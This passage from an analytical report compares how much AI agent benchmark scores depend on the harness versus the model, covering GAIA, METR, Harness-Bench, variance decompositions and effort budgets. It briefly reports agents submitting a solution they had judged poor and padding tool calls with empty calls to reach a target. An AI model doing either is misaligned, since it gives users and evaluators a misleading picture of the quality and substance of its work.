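Starace made four predictions. One was that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1, and Haiku did. Another was that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. That held for Anthropic's three models at Level 1, where the gap shrinks from 25 points to 3 as the models get stronger, but not at Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap of all. A third was that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 it clearly beat ReAct with Anthropic's models, but its advantages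 of 5.8 points with Gemini and 1.6 with GPT-5.5 could be chance. The last prediction, that planning first would help most with questions that come with files, also failed, although only 16 questions were of that type.

A difference in tools weakens the 28-point figure. Starace had originally planned to give all three harnesses the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser where the other two had web search, and it had no text editor. The other two harnesses, which both had a planning step, shared a set of tools. In Starace's statistical model, they raised Opus's log-odds of success over ReAct by almost the same amount, 1.20 and 1.29. The big difference is therefore between ReAct and the other two, and it might come from the search tool instead of the planning. Greater effort doesn't seem to explain it, because at Level 2 ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater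 and 6 for planner-then-executor, though one web search may replace several steps in a browser.

Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error code that the client software could not read, and 314 runs failed this way, most of them with the two planning harnesses. Counting those runs as wrong halves Opus's gap from 28 points to 14 and puts Gemini ahead of Opus in both harnesses. Excluding them may be too generous, because the fault arose when a model fetched a web page, and the remaining runs may have been on easier questions. The true gap in this set-up is probably between 14 and 28 points.

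Starace also ran every model with reasoning mode off to save money, although the plan had been to leave it on. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do some of the planning that these harnesses impose, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use. Each gap is the best score minus the worst, so it can't be negative, and chance alone will produce a gap of a few points. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points may be mostly due to chance.

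### Claude Code and Codex against simpler loops

In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a comparison with a very different result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It normally uses two general-purpose harnesses, a ReAct loop and Triframe. Before each action, Triframe calls the model several times to give advice, propose actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one. Readers had asked whether the coding products Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into, would give longer time horizons.

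METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with earlier runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap estimates how far a result depends on the particular tasks in the test. The analyst draws a new list of tasks at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculates both time horizons, and does this many times. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the redrawn tests, about what one would expect if the two harnesses were equally good. Codex came out behind in 85.5% of them, which leans towards Triframe but is below the roughly 97.5% that a conventional significance test requires.

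These percentages are not the share of tasks that each harness won, and they don't measure the size of the difference. A tiny but very consistent advantage could produce 99%, and a large but erratic one 60%. The test could also have missed a moderate difference, so finding none doesn't prove that the harnesses are equal.

METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes, while its tasks run from start to finish unattended. This may explain why these popular products did no better than a basic loop. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to save the changes. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A person at the keyboard would have caught both problems in seconds. Products also have to be pleasant, safe and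 quick to use, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

METR gave each model the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, which might have put a harness that uses more tokens at a disadvantage. Raising Claude Code's budget to 32 million barely changed its preliminary result. The comparison is less than ideal for Codex because METR used the standard GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that might suit that harness better.

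The two studies can both be right. METR compared good harnesses with each other, and the simple one it used for each model had done better than its other one in preliminary runs. Starace's 28-point gap came from comparing a default harness with one that had different tools, and Haiku's wide gap at Level 1 came from its score of only 23% with the planner-then-executor harness. It seems that a poorly matched harness can greatly lower a model's score, while the choice between two competent ones may make little difference.

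### What happens with more harnesses

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks and, on some of them, compared a harness designed for the benchmark with a generalist one. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task test of software repair and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. If the harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

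In the leaderboard's web-browsing results, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 to test in a harness called Browser-Use, while GPT-5 cost $171 in one called SeeAct, and their accuracy differed by only two points. The harness may not explain all of this ninefold difference in cost, because the models differed too. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a test that used only one harness would have favoured one company. Most of these results come from single runs, however, because repeating them would have cost too much.

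Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025) reports how much switching the harness changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects. The largest differences Epoch AI found were 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete comparison of models across harnesses. It tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 simulated work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, and gave partial credit for each requirement met. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. The tenth was a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another. No harness was best for all ten models.

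Some of the smaller gaps must be noise, since each combination ran only once. If a repeat run typically moved a score by 1.5 points, seven identical harnesses would show a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest scores by chance. As a better check, Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one part of the tasks, then compared that choice with a single shared harness on the rest. Matching harnesses to models changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points, though it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. For mean scores, then, avoiding a bad harness mattered much more than finding the ideal one.

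The largest change in score involves a change in effort. In *Autolab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make working programs faster over several hours, scoring them from 0 to 1. On 25 of the tasks, the model Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a light harness called pi-mono and 0.64 in a version of mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness. That version included a prompt telling the model not to submit its first working solution and to keep optimising, and Kimi's cost per attempt rose from $0.40 to $2.05. Because the harness caused the extra spending, the whole 0.43 gain is an effect of choosing that harness, but it does not show that the harness makes better use of the same budget. GPT-5.4, which had the highest score of the four models tested in pi-mono, at 0.50, did no better with the persistent prompt than in the benchmark's usual harness.

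### Better harnesses and repaired interfaces

Some harness gains come from removing a fault. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "intent-execution gap", a mismatch between the action a model specifies and the action the harness carries out, or between the actual result and the result the harness returns to the model. For example, a model may specify a replacement for one call to a function, and the harness replaces every matching call in the file. Or a harness may shorten a long output and cut out the failed test that the model needed in its input. Either fault lowers the score of a model that could have done the task.

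Such mismatches often affect one family of models and not another. GPT models tend to edit code with a command called `apply_patch`, which has its own format, and do worse without it. Grok 4.20 did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but did better when Gupta and colleagues split it into two tools with the same functions. Line numbers help most models to read a file, but Grok confused them with the text. Claude models responded well when encouraged to use tools with a target of 50 or 100 calls, but Gemini and Grok, given the same target, often made empty calls until they reached it.

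Gupta and colleagues built one simple harness with clear feedback and a few adjustments for each model family. It matched 44 and exceeded 17 of 66 scores that model developers had published. Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-bench Pro, where the public test files can reveal later versions of the code and inflate scores. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need its developer's own harness to perform well, provided that the interface suits it. The comparison doesn't show how much each adjustment contributed, and the developers' tests may have differed in other ways.

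Repairing a fault in the harness lets the model's existing decisions take effect. Other harness features add work, such as a second check of the answer or a search for relevant files. The two can be hard to tell apart, but the distinction matters when a company releases a new model and an improved harness together. If the new harness fixes a fault that limited the old model, the old model could have done some of the work credited to the new one with the same fix.

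The service that supplies the model can also introduce faults. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, and that these problems were worse with newly released models. It also cites the AI company MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark depending only on which interface the tester used to call the model, nearly as large as Starace's biggest gap. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced a model with a newer version under the same name, so the model may change even in an experiment that appears to hold it fixed. They also had to discard all their results from one harness because its built-in examples included questions from the test.

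### Does the harness matter less as models improve?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its benefit should shrink with each generation of models. Harness-Bench provides some evidence for this. Models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But even for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks completed in full varied by 9 points across harnesses.

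*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses on five Qwen and five DeepSeek models: mini-SWE-agent, which works through a command line, and OpenCode, a full coding product. On 300 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.00 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. If the two harnesses gave different results on a fifth of the tasks, each advantage would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the decline is suggestive at best.

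Hu and colleagues also collected results from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. The OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The advantage also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.57 to 0.25, so the smaller gap isn't just a result of scores bunching up near 100%.

DeepSeek's models showed a different pattern. OpenCode helped the middle models most. It did little for DeepSeek-R1, the weakest, and the strongest model scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with the simple harness. Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't make use of a complicated harness and strong models don't need one for this kind of task.

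On harder work the trend reversed. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a whole program from scratch, and GitTaskBench asks it to solve open-ended problems using existing code. On both, only the more capable models gained consistently from OpenCode. For the strongest model in each family the contrast is large:

| Advantage of OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent | Repairing software | Rebuilding a program |
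|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 points | 8.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 points | 7.3 points |

This pattern helps explain Starace's failed prediction. Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from a better harness on the easier GAIA questions and the most on the harder ones. A harness seems to help most when a model is good enough to use it but not good enough to manage without it. As models improve, the tasks that fit this description get harder, so the harness effect shifts to harder tasks instead of disappearing. Companies tend to announce new models with their hardest achievements, where the harness is likely to matter. The evidence for this is still thin because it comes from a few model families and mostly from single runs.

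Hu and colleagues also tested which parts of a harness help by adding features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and running all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the two strongest models, Qwen and DeepSeek. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Specialised helper agents, which studied the original program's behaviour and tested the copy against it, added 5.9 and 4.5. Shortening the history cut the text sent to the model by more than half but lowered scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, apparently because it removed details that the model needed later. All the features together added 7.4 and 6.2 points, less than the sum of the separate gains from the tools and helper agents. The combined harness sent the models only 16% and 7% more text, so the extra text was probably not the main reason for the gain.

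### Native and shared harnesses

Choosing a harness is even harder when a company has trained the model to work inside a particular one. In reinforcement learning, a common form of such training, the developer runs the model on many tasks in a harness, scores the results, and adjusts the network to make successful sequences of actions more likely. Along with general skills, the model learns the names of that harness's tools, the format of its commands and the kind of feedback to expect. Gupta and colleagues attribute the habits of GPT and Grok models to their training.

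Testing each model in its developer's own harness lets it work under familiar conditions, but gives an advantage to a model whose developer built better software. A shared harness removes that difference but may favour a model that trained with similar tools. A very simple shared harness avoids obvious favouritism, but it can hide a new model's ability to use a tool that the harness lacks.

The same difficulty arises when comparing two generations of models from one company. Suppose the company trained last year's model and this year's model each in that year's harness. Running both models in either harness puts the one trained in the other harness at a disadvantage. The difference between the results of these two comparisons is the interaction described earlier, and some of it may only reflect each model's familiarity with the harness it was trained in.

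Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading product for finding out what the best current systems can do. It warns against customising the harness for each model, because the tester may end up tuning the harness to the test. Gupta and colleagues compromise by using one common design with small adjustments to the interface. A standard harness must also stay the same over time to be useful for tracking progress. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for that test in February 2026, so scores from before and after are not directly comparable.

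A model does not always do better in its own developer's harness. In Harness-Bench, all three OpenAI models did worse on the general tasks in Codex, OpenAI's harness, than in Anthropic's Claude Code. On a smaller set of 26 tasks involving images and other media, Codex was the best harness for two of the three models.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, compared native, shared and minimal harnesses directly. Their benchmark gives an agent one photograph of a room and asks it to write code for a 3D simulation in which a robot could open the doors and drawers. The main results have each model in its native harness. On 30 of the tasks they also ran three of the models in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, with these average scores out of 100:

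| Model | Native harness | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | (same as native) | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.6 | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 20.2 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

None of the three models that ran in several harnesses scored highest in its own harness. Claude Code raised the scores of GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek but lowered GLM's, so using it as the shared harness would have made GLM look worse than it is.

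Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 16.4 points when each uses its native harness and by 12.3 when both use Claude Code, so about 4 points of the original lead came from GPT-6 Astra's harness. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rest comes mainly from the model. They did not run Opus in any other harness, which would have tested this properly. But Opus would have to lose more than 13 points in mini-SWE-agent to fall behind GPT-6 Astra there, and no other model's score varied by more than about 5 points across the three harnesses. Wu and colleagues are therefore probably right that Opus is the better model at this task, though not about the exact size of its lead.

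The same experiment varied how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra did at each step. Within Codex, its score ranged from 36.4 at the medium setting to 48.9 at the highest, three times the difference between its best and worst harnesses.

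## Do models or harnesses account for more of the differences between agents?

Two papers from 2026 reached nearly opposite answers about whether agents' scores vary more with the model or the harness. In May, Zhang and colleagues reported that scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. In November, Bulut, in *Model or Scaffold?*, attributed 81% of the variation in ability on one coding benchmark to the model and 14% to the harness. The results conflict mostly because the studies included different models and harnesses.

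### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues argue in their Binding Constraint Thesis that the choice of harness often affects scores as much as the choice of model, or more. They limit the claim to leading models of comparable ability on long tasks, where an agent has to use tools, manage a growing record and recover from errors. Their reasoning comes from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does. In an agent, the harness determines how soon the model receives feedback about an error. A better model makes fewer errors, but it can't use feedback it doesn't receive. This is a good reason to expect harnesses to affect scores, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

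To measure them, the paper defines two variances. With $B(M,H)$ for the score of model $M$ in harness $H$,

$$HV(M) = \text{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \text{Var}_M[B(M,H)].$$

Harness variance, $HV(M)$, is the spread of one model's scores across harnesses, and model variance, $MV(H)$, is the spread of different models' scores in one harness. Both are average squared distances from the mean, so they are in squared percentage points.

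Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in three harnesses of their own. The minimal harness kept every step in an ever-longer record, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved one shortened the record, retrieved relevant older steps and retried failures. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could go back to an earlier state. Each combination ran twice, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The average scores, in percent, were:

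| | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| **Harness variance** | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The harness variances average 18.48 and the model variances 2.37, which gives the ratio of 7.8.

Wang and colleagues prove that in a complete grid, the average harness variance equals the variance of the harnesses' overall means plus the interaction, and the average model variance equals the variance of the models' overall means plus the same interaction. In this table, the models account for 3% of the variation, the harnesses for 88% and the interaction for 9%. Without the interaction, the ratio of harness to model variance would be about 30 instead of 7.8.

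### Could chance explain the model differences?

A different sample of 100 tasks would give different scores. In a single run, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 4.9 points. A second run lowers this to 3.5 points at best, and barely lowers it if the agent solves the same tasks both times. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise because they all attempted the same tasks. But if two models gave different results on a fifth of the tasks, the gap between their scores would have a 95% margin of error of up to 9 points, compared with a largest observed gap of 5 points between models in any one harness.

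Three equally good models that disagreed this often could show a model variance of up to 6.7 just by chance, depending on which tasks were sampled. The observed average is 2.37, so the table gives no good evidence that the models differ, and a ratio with such a small and uncertain denominator can't be precise.

The evidence for the harness effect is stronger. Switching from the minimal harness to the full one raises the average score by 10 points, and every model gains at least 8.5 points.

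Repeating the runs only tests whether the scores are stable on these tasks. The two runs of each combination never differ by more than one point. That is surprisingly close, since two runs would differ by more than a point about half the time if only 10 of the 100 tasks were toss-ups. The scores seem repeatable on these tasks, but the order of the models could still change on others.

Zhang and colleagues also count rank reversals, where one model beats another in one harness and loses to it in another. They found six in nine comparisons and concluded that interactions between models and harnesses are too large to ignore. But six is the maximum for a table of this size, because each pair of models can reverse in at most two of the three pairs of harnesses. Random rankings would reach six 47% of the time. Two of the six reversals also depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved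 harness, which comes from a single task in one of the two runs.

### Closely matched models and unequal harnesses

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were so close: 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. Such a choice causes what statisticians call restriction of range, where a factor seems to matter less because it varies so little within the sample. For example, if a university admits only students with almost identical exam marks, those marks will hardly predict who gets a good degree.

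The harnesses, by contrast, were deliberately unequal. Leaving out the minimal harness lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3. If we instead keep the same harnesses and add a hypothetical fourth model that scores 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness, model variance becomes about four times harness variance.

Their evidence from public leaderboards has a similar limitation. In a shared harness on SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that harness to Claude Code. But the top six models on any leaderboard will tend to have similar scores. The thesis applies only to comparable models, and a buyer choosing among the leaders does face that situation. Still, restricting the claim in this way makes it much more likely to be true, because it excludes large differences between models.

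Wang and colleagues' medical benchmark shows restriction of range within a single set of results. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness accounted for less variance than the model when all five models were included (0.64 times as much), but more when only the three models in the paper's main table were included (1.45 times as much).

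### Bulut's model of ability

Bulut did not run new tests, but analysed results that developers had submitted to public leaderboards. The method is item response theory, which examiners use to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. Here the candidates are runs, each of which pairs a model with a harness, and the questions are tasks. The equation is

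$$\ln\frac{P(y_{aj}=1)}{1-P(y_{aj}=1)} = \beta_0 + \mu_{m(a)} + \gamma_{s(a)} + \delta_a - \mathbf{x}_j^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} - \varepsilon_j.$$

- The left side is the log-odds that run $a$ solves task $j$.
- $\beta_0$ is a baseline that applies to every run and task.
- $\mu_{m(a)}$ is the contribution of the model, which is the same in every harness.
- $\gamma_{s(a)}$ is the contribution of the harness, which is the same for every model.
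- $\delta_a$, the pair term, is whatever is left of the run's ability. It contains the interaction, but also chance differences between runs and anything that the names of the model and harness don't reveal, such as the number of attempts.
- $\mathbf{x}_j^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the part of the task's difficulty that known features predict. For SWE-bench Verified, the feature is the software project that the task comes from.
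- $\varepsilon_j$ is the rest of the task's difficulty.

The analysis treats $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ as draws from three normal distributions, estimates the variance of each distribution, and divides each variance by the sum of the three to get the shares. The second benchmark in the table, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line, usually with five attempts at each. Brackets give 95% intervals.

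| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses appear with only one model. When a model and a harness appear only together, their effects can't be separated, so the assumed normal distributions largely determine the split. For the second row, Bulut kept only models that ran in at least two harnesses and harnesses that ran with at least two models, which left 10 of each. The intervals are wide, and the harness term is not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so these 35 runs are compatible with harnesses contributing almost nothing or more than a third.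 The evidence from Terminal-Bench is much stronger, since 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one harness.

Predicting the scores of unseen combinations of model and harness is a more practical test. Bulut hid some runs and predicted their scores from other runs that used the same model or the same harness. Knowing the harness as well as the model helped very little. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 when averaging the same model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench, the predictions were off by 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the model's average.

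Harnesses can account for a small share of the variance and still make a useful difference. On Bulut's estimates, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a Terminal-Bench task in an average harness would have a 38% chance in a harness one standard deviation below average and a 62% chance in one a standard deviation above. Averaged over easy and hard tasks, the difference would be smaller, perhaps half as large, or about the size of the 10-point gain that Zhang and colleagues found. The same calculation for models gives a range from 18% to 82%. The two papers may therefore roughly agree about the absolute effect of harnesses, and disagree about their share of the variance because Bulut's models vary much more. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026 and solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of tasks.

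### Does a model's ability carry over to other harnesses?

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, had earlier fitted a simpler version of this equation, with no pair term. An agent's ability is the sum of a model ability $\theta_m$ and a harness ability $\theta_s$, and its chance of solving a task of difficulty $\beta_j$ is

$$P(y_{msj}=1) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j),$$

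where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. They concluded that the two abilities add up without interacting.

Their evidence for adding the two abilities, rather than combining them in some other way, is weak. They measured how often the equation gives a real success a higher probability than a real failure. This happens 93.9% of the time when the abilities are added and 93.7% of the time when only the larger one is used. Much of this accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. When Bulut tested directly for a pair term, both benchmarks needed a small one.

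A better check uses Terminus 2, a harness in which Terminal-Bench's creators ran many models themselves. If the estimates separate model from harness correctly, a model's estimated ability should correlate with its results in that one harness. Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974. But their estimates included the Terminus 2 runs, and the average model had run in only about three harnesses, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. Bulut repeated the check without the Terminus 2 runs and still found a correlation of 0.95 across 25 models. This is good evidence that models of widely varying ability rank in much the same order from one harness to another.

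The correlation doesn't show that the gaps between models are the right size. If better harnesses had widened every gap by a third, the correlation would be the same. Ge and colleagues also warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

### Old and new versions under one name

Bulut's study is less useful for comparing successive models because it removes version numbers from the names of SWE-bench harnesses, so a 2024 version and a 2026 version have the same $\gamma$. Suppose an old model solves 40% of tasks in version 1 of a harness, a new model solves 60% in version 2, and the improvements in version 2 account for 8 of those 20 points. Because $\gamma$ is the same for both versions, the 8 points can appear only in the new model's term or the pair term. Newer models usually run in newer versions, so the study will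 tend to count progress in harnesses as progress in models.

Bulut acknowledges that the pair term includes differences between versions. The data contain signs of such differences. When a second submission had the same model and harness names as an earlier one, its ability fell within the 95% prediction interval only 58% of the time. Nobody has measured how much this inflates the model's share. The problem is probably smaller for Terminal-Bench, where the submissions cover only eight months.

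Ge and colleagues rated some versions of the same harness separately, and their results suggest that a newer version isn't always better. They gave SWE-agent an ability of −0.71 and SWE-agent 1.0 one of −0.82. These estimates are rough because 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once.

Some of the difference attributed to harnesses can also come from effort, such as the time allowed for each task. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit that corrected faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, reports that switching the harness from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered an OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 points on the corrected version. Raising the time limit for each task closed the gap, because Terminus 2 was slower and had mostly been running out of time.

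### Ranges, best choices and shares

*How good is your harness?*, a 2026 conference paper, also analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0 and concluded that the harness matters as much as the model, because choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. This is compatible with Bulut's 88% and 8% on the same benchmark. For example, if five models' scores differ from the typical score by −40, 0, 0, 0 and +10 points, and five harnesses' scores differ by −10, 0, 0, 0 and +10, choosing the best of either gains 10 points over a typical choice. Yet the models account for 88% of the variance, because one of them is very weak. Part of the measured gain from the best harness is also likely to be luck, because the highest of many rough estimates tends to be too high, and the estimates are roughest for harnesses with few runs.

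The range between the best and worst scores tends to grow as testers add more entries, so comparing ranges can also mislead. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 350 software-repair tasks in eight programming languages. An earlier version of the paper reported a range of 29.4 points across nine models in one harness, and 27.4 points across five harnesses with two models. Because the number of entries differs, the two ranges are not directly comparable, and their similarity doesn't show that models and harnesses are almost equally important.

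The revised version tests each of seven harnesses with each of three models, with three runs of each combination. The gap between the best and worst harnesses is 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 for each of the other two models. Applying the same arithmetic as before to the published scores gives 77% for the model, 18% for the harness and 5% for the interaction, close to Bulut's figures. These shares also depend heavily on Qwen, the weakest of the three models. Without it, they become 64%, 34% and 2%. The harness's share nearly doubles, even though the model with the widest harness gap has been removed, because the scores of the remaining two models are closer together.

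One weak model can instead make harnesses appear to account for more of the differences if its scores vary greatly between them. Yao and colleagues found gaps between harnesses of less than 10 points for nine models and 39 points for the tenth. Variance is calculated from squared differences, so the tenth model probably contributes more harness variance than the other nine combined.

The answer also depends on whether the comparison includes a faulty harness. Zheng and colleagues tested GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness with two ways of submitting a solution. The model solved 71.2% of the tasks when it edited the files directly, but 19.3% when it had to write out the changes as a formatted patch, mainly because 69% of the patches could not be applied. That 52-point difference is larger than any difference between models in the grid. Adding the faulty version as an eighth harness would make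 harnesses look far more important, but the result would be of little use for choosing between working products.

### From a share to a particular upgrade

A variance share therefore depends on which agents are compared, and no single figure holds for AI agents in general. Similarly, if every field on a farm gets the same fertiliser, differences in seed can explain much of the variation in yield but fertiliser explains none of it, even though the crops need fertiliser to grow.

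People choosing among this month's leading models are closer to the situation in Zhang and colleagues' grid, and would benefit from working on the harness, especially if their current one lacks basic features. Bulut's data is more relevant to why the agents of 2026 outperform those of 2023. Models clearly matter most in that data, though the merged versions probably exaggerate the models' share.

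Neither share can be used to divide the gain from one upgrade. The made-up company described earlier scored 20% with the old model and harness, 35% with only the new model, 30% with only the new harness and 60% with both. Of its 40-point gain, 15 points, or 38%, appeared only when both changes were in place. Yet the interaction accounts for only 6% of the variance among the four scores, because variance depends on each score's distance from the average of all four, not on the gain from the old system to the new one. A particular release could therefore have a large interaction even though Bulut's pair shares are only 4% and 5%. Measuring that interaction requires scores for the old and new models in both harnesses.

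## How can effort be matched across model generations?

A test of two models in two harnesses can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness only if effort is the same in all four combinations. Evaluators could give each combination the same budget per task, such as a million tokens, $10 or an hour, but the choice between these can change the result because models of different generations use tokens, money and time at different rates.

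### Units of effort

| Equal budget in | What can still differ | Which model this can favour |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Computing and price per token | The larger one, often the newer |
| Dollars | Tokens and attempts | The one with the lower price on the day |
| Attempts | Length of each attempt | The one that works longer before stopping |
| Wall-clock time | Tokens generated | The one on faster hardware |
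| Computing operations | Time and money | The one that needs more memory or communication per operation |
| Human hours | Everything the machines do | The one with the larger machine budget |

Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each active parameter (adjustable number) in the network. If an old model has 50 billion active parameters and a new one has 200 billion, generating a million tokens with the new model takes about four times as much computing. Equal token budgets therefore give the new model an advantage if the aim is to compare what each model can achieve with the same amount of computing.

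Tokens also differ in price. A harness usually resends the whole history at each step, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that this cached input costs 29% of the full price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A cap on total tokens ignores this discount and counts cached tokens in full.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports large differences in token use between harnesses, though problems with counting tokens may explain part of them. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, then divided all the tokens used, including those from failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harness Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, a 41-fold difference. With MiniMax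 M2.5, the difference was 42-fold. Yet each model's pass rates in the three harnesses were within 8 percentage points.

Goose's total is suspiciously low. It averages about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, while a harness that resends its instructions and history each turn would normally need thousands. Vats and Golev took Goose's count from a different field than they used for the other two harnesses, and it may leave out some of the repeated text. They say accounting differences may contribute to the 40-fold ratio, but they consider the ratio robust. Liu and Han priced each kind of token separately in three harnesses, two of which were not in the earlier study, and found much smaller gaps. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

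Agents given the same time limit can still use very different numbers of tokens. In the room-reconstruction test described earlier, Wu and colleagues gave every agent up to 240 minutes of active time per task, and the agents' average output ranged from 59,000 to 330,000 tokens. Counting computing operations would avoid differences in server speed, but it requires knowing the sizes of the models, which companies rarely publish. Operations also don't fully measure the capacity to run agents, because that depends on memory and communication between chips too. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

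Measuring effort in dollars makes it possible to include every kind of cost. METR (2026), in *Expenditure Horizon*, adds up the cost of tokens, experiments and human labour, and looks for the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent. Including all these costs matters when the agent's tokens are a small part of the total. If a search for security flaws costs $2,000 in model charges and takes engineers 200 hours to check, matching only the $2,000 would miss most of the effort.

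### The falling price of a given score

Prices change so fast that a dollar budget should be reported with a date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and estimates that it has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question. A $30 budget paid for about 100 questions at the first price and more than 70,000 at the second.

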